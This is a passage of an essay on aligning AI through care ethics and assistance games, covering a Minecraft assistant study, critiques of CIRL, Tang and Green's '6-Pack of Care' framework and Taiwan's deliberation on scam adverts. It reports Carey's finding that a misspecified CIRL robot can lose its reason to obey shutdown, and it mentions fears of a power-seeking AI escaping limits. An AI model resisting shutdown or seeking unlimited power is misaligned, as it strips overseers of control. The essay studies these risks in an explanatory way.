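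A simulated player working alone finished 71% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the player needed only 158 actions, and they finished 80% together. In a study, the assistant also saved real players work, and they rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height from that correction and removed the other extra blocks itself.

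The robot talking to the woman with the cardigan needs this ability. But Minecraft is a favourable case, since every block is either right or wrong and the plan never changes. Imitation also still plays a part. The assistant needs a model of how people behave to interpret what a player does, and Laidlaw and colleagues got their best results with a model that combined planning with imitation of human players.

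Critics doubt that there is always a θ to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured against each other. If he was right, there may be no fixed rate at which a patient would trade safety for independence, and so none for a robot to discover. The robot may also change what she wants by helping her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied the related case of people who are still finding out what they like. In its simulations, a robot that assumed people already knew was worse than no robot in almost every case. Someone in the first weeks after a stroke is often still finding out what they like.

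The safety argument can also fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its developers make a mistake in its range of possible goals or in the starting probabilities it gives them.

Computation is another limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together. Over time, these methods guarantee about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held belief about the limits of computers is wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning a full game is still too slow to do while helping someone, but it gives exact solutions for cases where a single step can settle what the person wants, as asking "Shall I hold your elbow?"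 often does.

The basic game also has only one human, who in a hospital could be the patient, her nurse or the manager who pays for the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people who want different things. Each person may gain by exaggerating, for instance by acting as if a small preference were a desperate need. People have less reason to mislead the robot if they have to live with the choices they make while it watches. But well-known theorems about voting apply to these games, and they imply that no method of combining people's wishes has every property one would want.

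### Care ethics as a way to govern AI

Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, use care itself as the model. Their framework, the 6-Pack of Care, extends Tronto's phases of care, including her view that care isn't finished until the recipient has responded. They introduced it in Accelerating AI Ethics' podcast *6-Pack of Care* (2025). The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents it as a complement to technical work on alignment. The project's website, Civic AI, turns each principle into a test.

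| Principle | Matching idea in Tronto | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | What do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss? |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? |
| Competence | Care-giving | Does the system work in practice, and can it fail safely? |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Can the people affected contest a result and force a repair? |
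| Solidarity | Caring with | Does cooperating pay better than trapping users? |
| Symbiosis | None: Tang and Green's addition | Does the system stay local and shut down when its work is done? |

The framework calls for many small AI systems instead of one that serves everybody. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang calls them kami, after the Shinto spirits that each belong to one river or tree. Each would have a limited budget and an end date, and would need fresh democratic approval to take on anything new. The online discussion *plurality and 6pack care* quotes the project's example of a chatbot that helps people apply for emergency cash after a flood. It keeps each message in the original language beside a translation. Everyone who contributes can see how the city used their words and press a button to say "that's not what I meant".

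Communities would take their time setting limits, and the system could act quickly within them. According to Civic AI's answers to objections, a contract would name who is responsible, set money aside for compensation and list the events that make the system pause. An imitator has no comparable safeguards, because neither its demonstrator nor its training data gives the people affected any power over it.

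The main evidence comes from Taiwan, where scammers used AI to fake videos of famous people giving investment advice. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages asking citizens what to do. A representative group of 447 people then discussed the question in 44 online groups, while AI systems transcribed and summarised what they said. More than 85% supported the final package, and parliament passed new laws within months. AI Frontiers reports that the scam adverts had gone by 2025. This is good evidence that ordinary people can quickly agree on rules for technology. But the rules were for advertising platforms, and nobody used the process to change how an AI model behaves.

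Some commenters in *plurality and 6pack care* object that the framework assumes AI systems already follow instructions, and that a group of modest systems would lose to one that sought power without limit. Tang replies that getting a single system to follow instructions is a separate problem, and that good defences could make cooperation the winning strategy. Civic AI concedes that the framework offers only partial protection against an AI that escapes all limits. Tang also accepts that no procedure can replace human moral attention. The framework therefore can't give an imitating AI what it lacks, but it can make what is missing easier to notice and correct.

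### How far the analogy with care goes

Some features of good care also apply to AI in general. A hand under the elbow or blunt advice about a marriage can help one person and harm another. Most people can recognize rudeness or condescension but couldn't write a complete rule against it, so machines will probably always learn such standards partly from examples. And people who receive help notice faults that experts miss. Imitation is a reasonable way to start in these areas, as long as the system can perceive what its demonstrators perceived, a person can take over, and the people it serves can correct it.

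The analogy first fails at scale. Suppose one reply in a million does serious harm. A nurse who gives a hundred replies a day would do such harm about once in 27 years. A system that copied her perfectly and gave a billion replies a day would do it a thousand times a day. Different nurses also make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch one, whereas copies of the same system are likely to miss the same mistakes. The bound on rare events that Cohen and colleagues proved also weakens the longer the imitator acts.

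A nurse can usually see the person she might hurt, but an AI system often affects strangers. If a landlord asks a chatbot to write an eviction letter, the landlord can say whether the letter is good, but the tenant isn't in the conversation. Keeping systems local doesn't remove this problem. After Taiwan's law took effect, Meta moved the scam adverts to nearby places without such rules, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Civic AI. The people who saw the adverts there had not been at any of the 44 tables. Civic AI leaves open who should decide where "local" ends. For strangers, rights and impartial rules may matter more than attentiveness, and Tang agrees with Tronto that care in politics depends on institutions that already protect strangers.

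A carer also puts one person's good first, but much of public life involves conflicts between people. Sometimes discussion reveals that the conflict is smaller than it looked. In Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage, one side was mostly arguing about the rights of couples and the other about ties between families, so a law could let couples marry without creating ties between their families. But two patients who need the last intensive care bed cannot both have it. Civic AI proposes to judge a process partly by whether the people who lose still accept it as fair, which is a sensible test for a hospital's rules on who gets the bed. A machine could not learn those rules from recordings of two nurses, each doing everything she can for her own patient.
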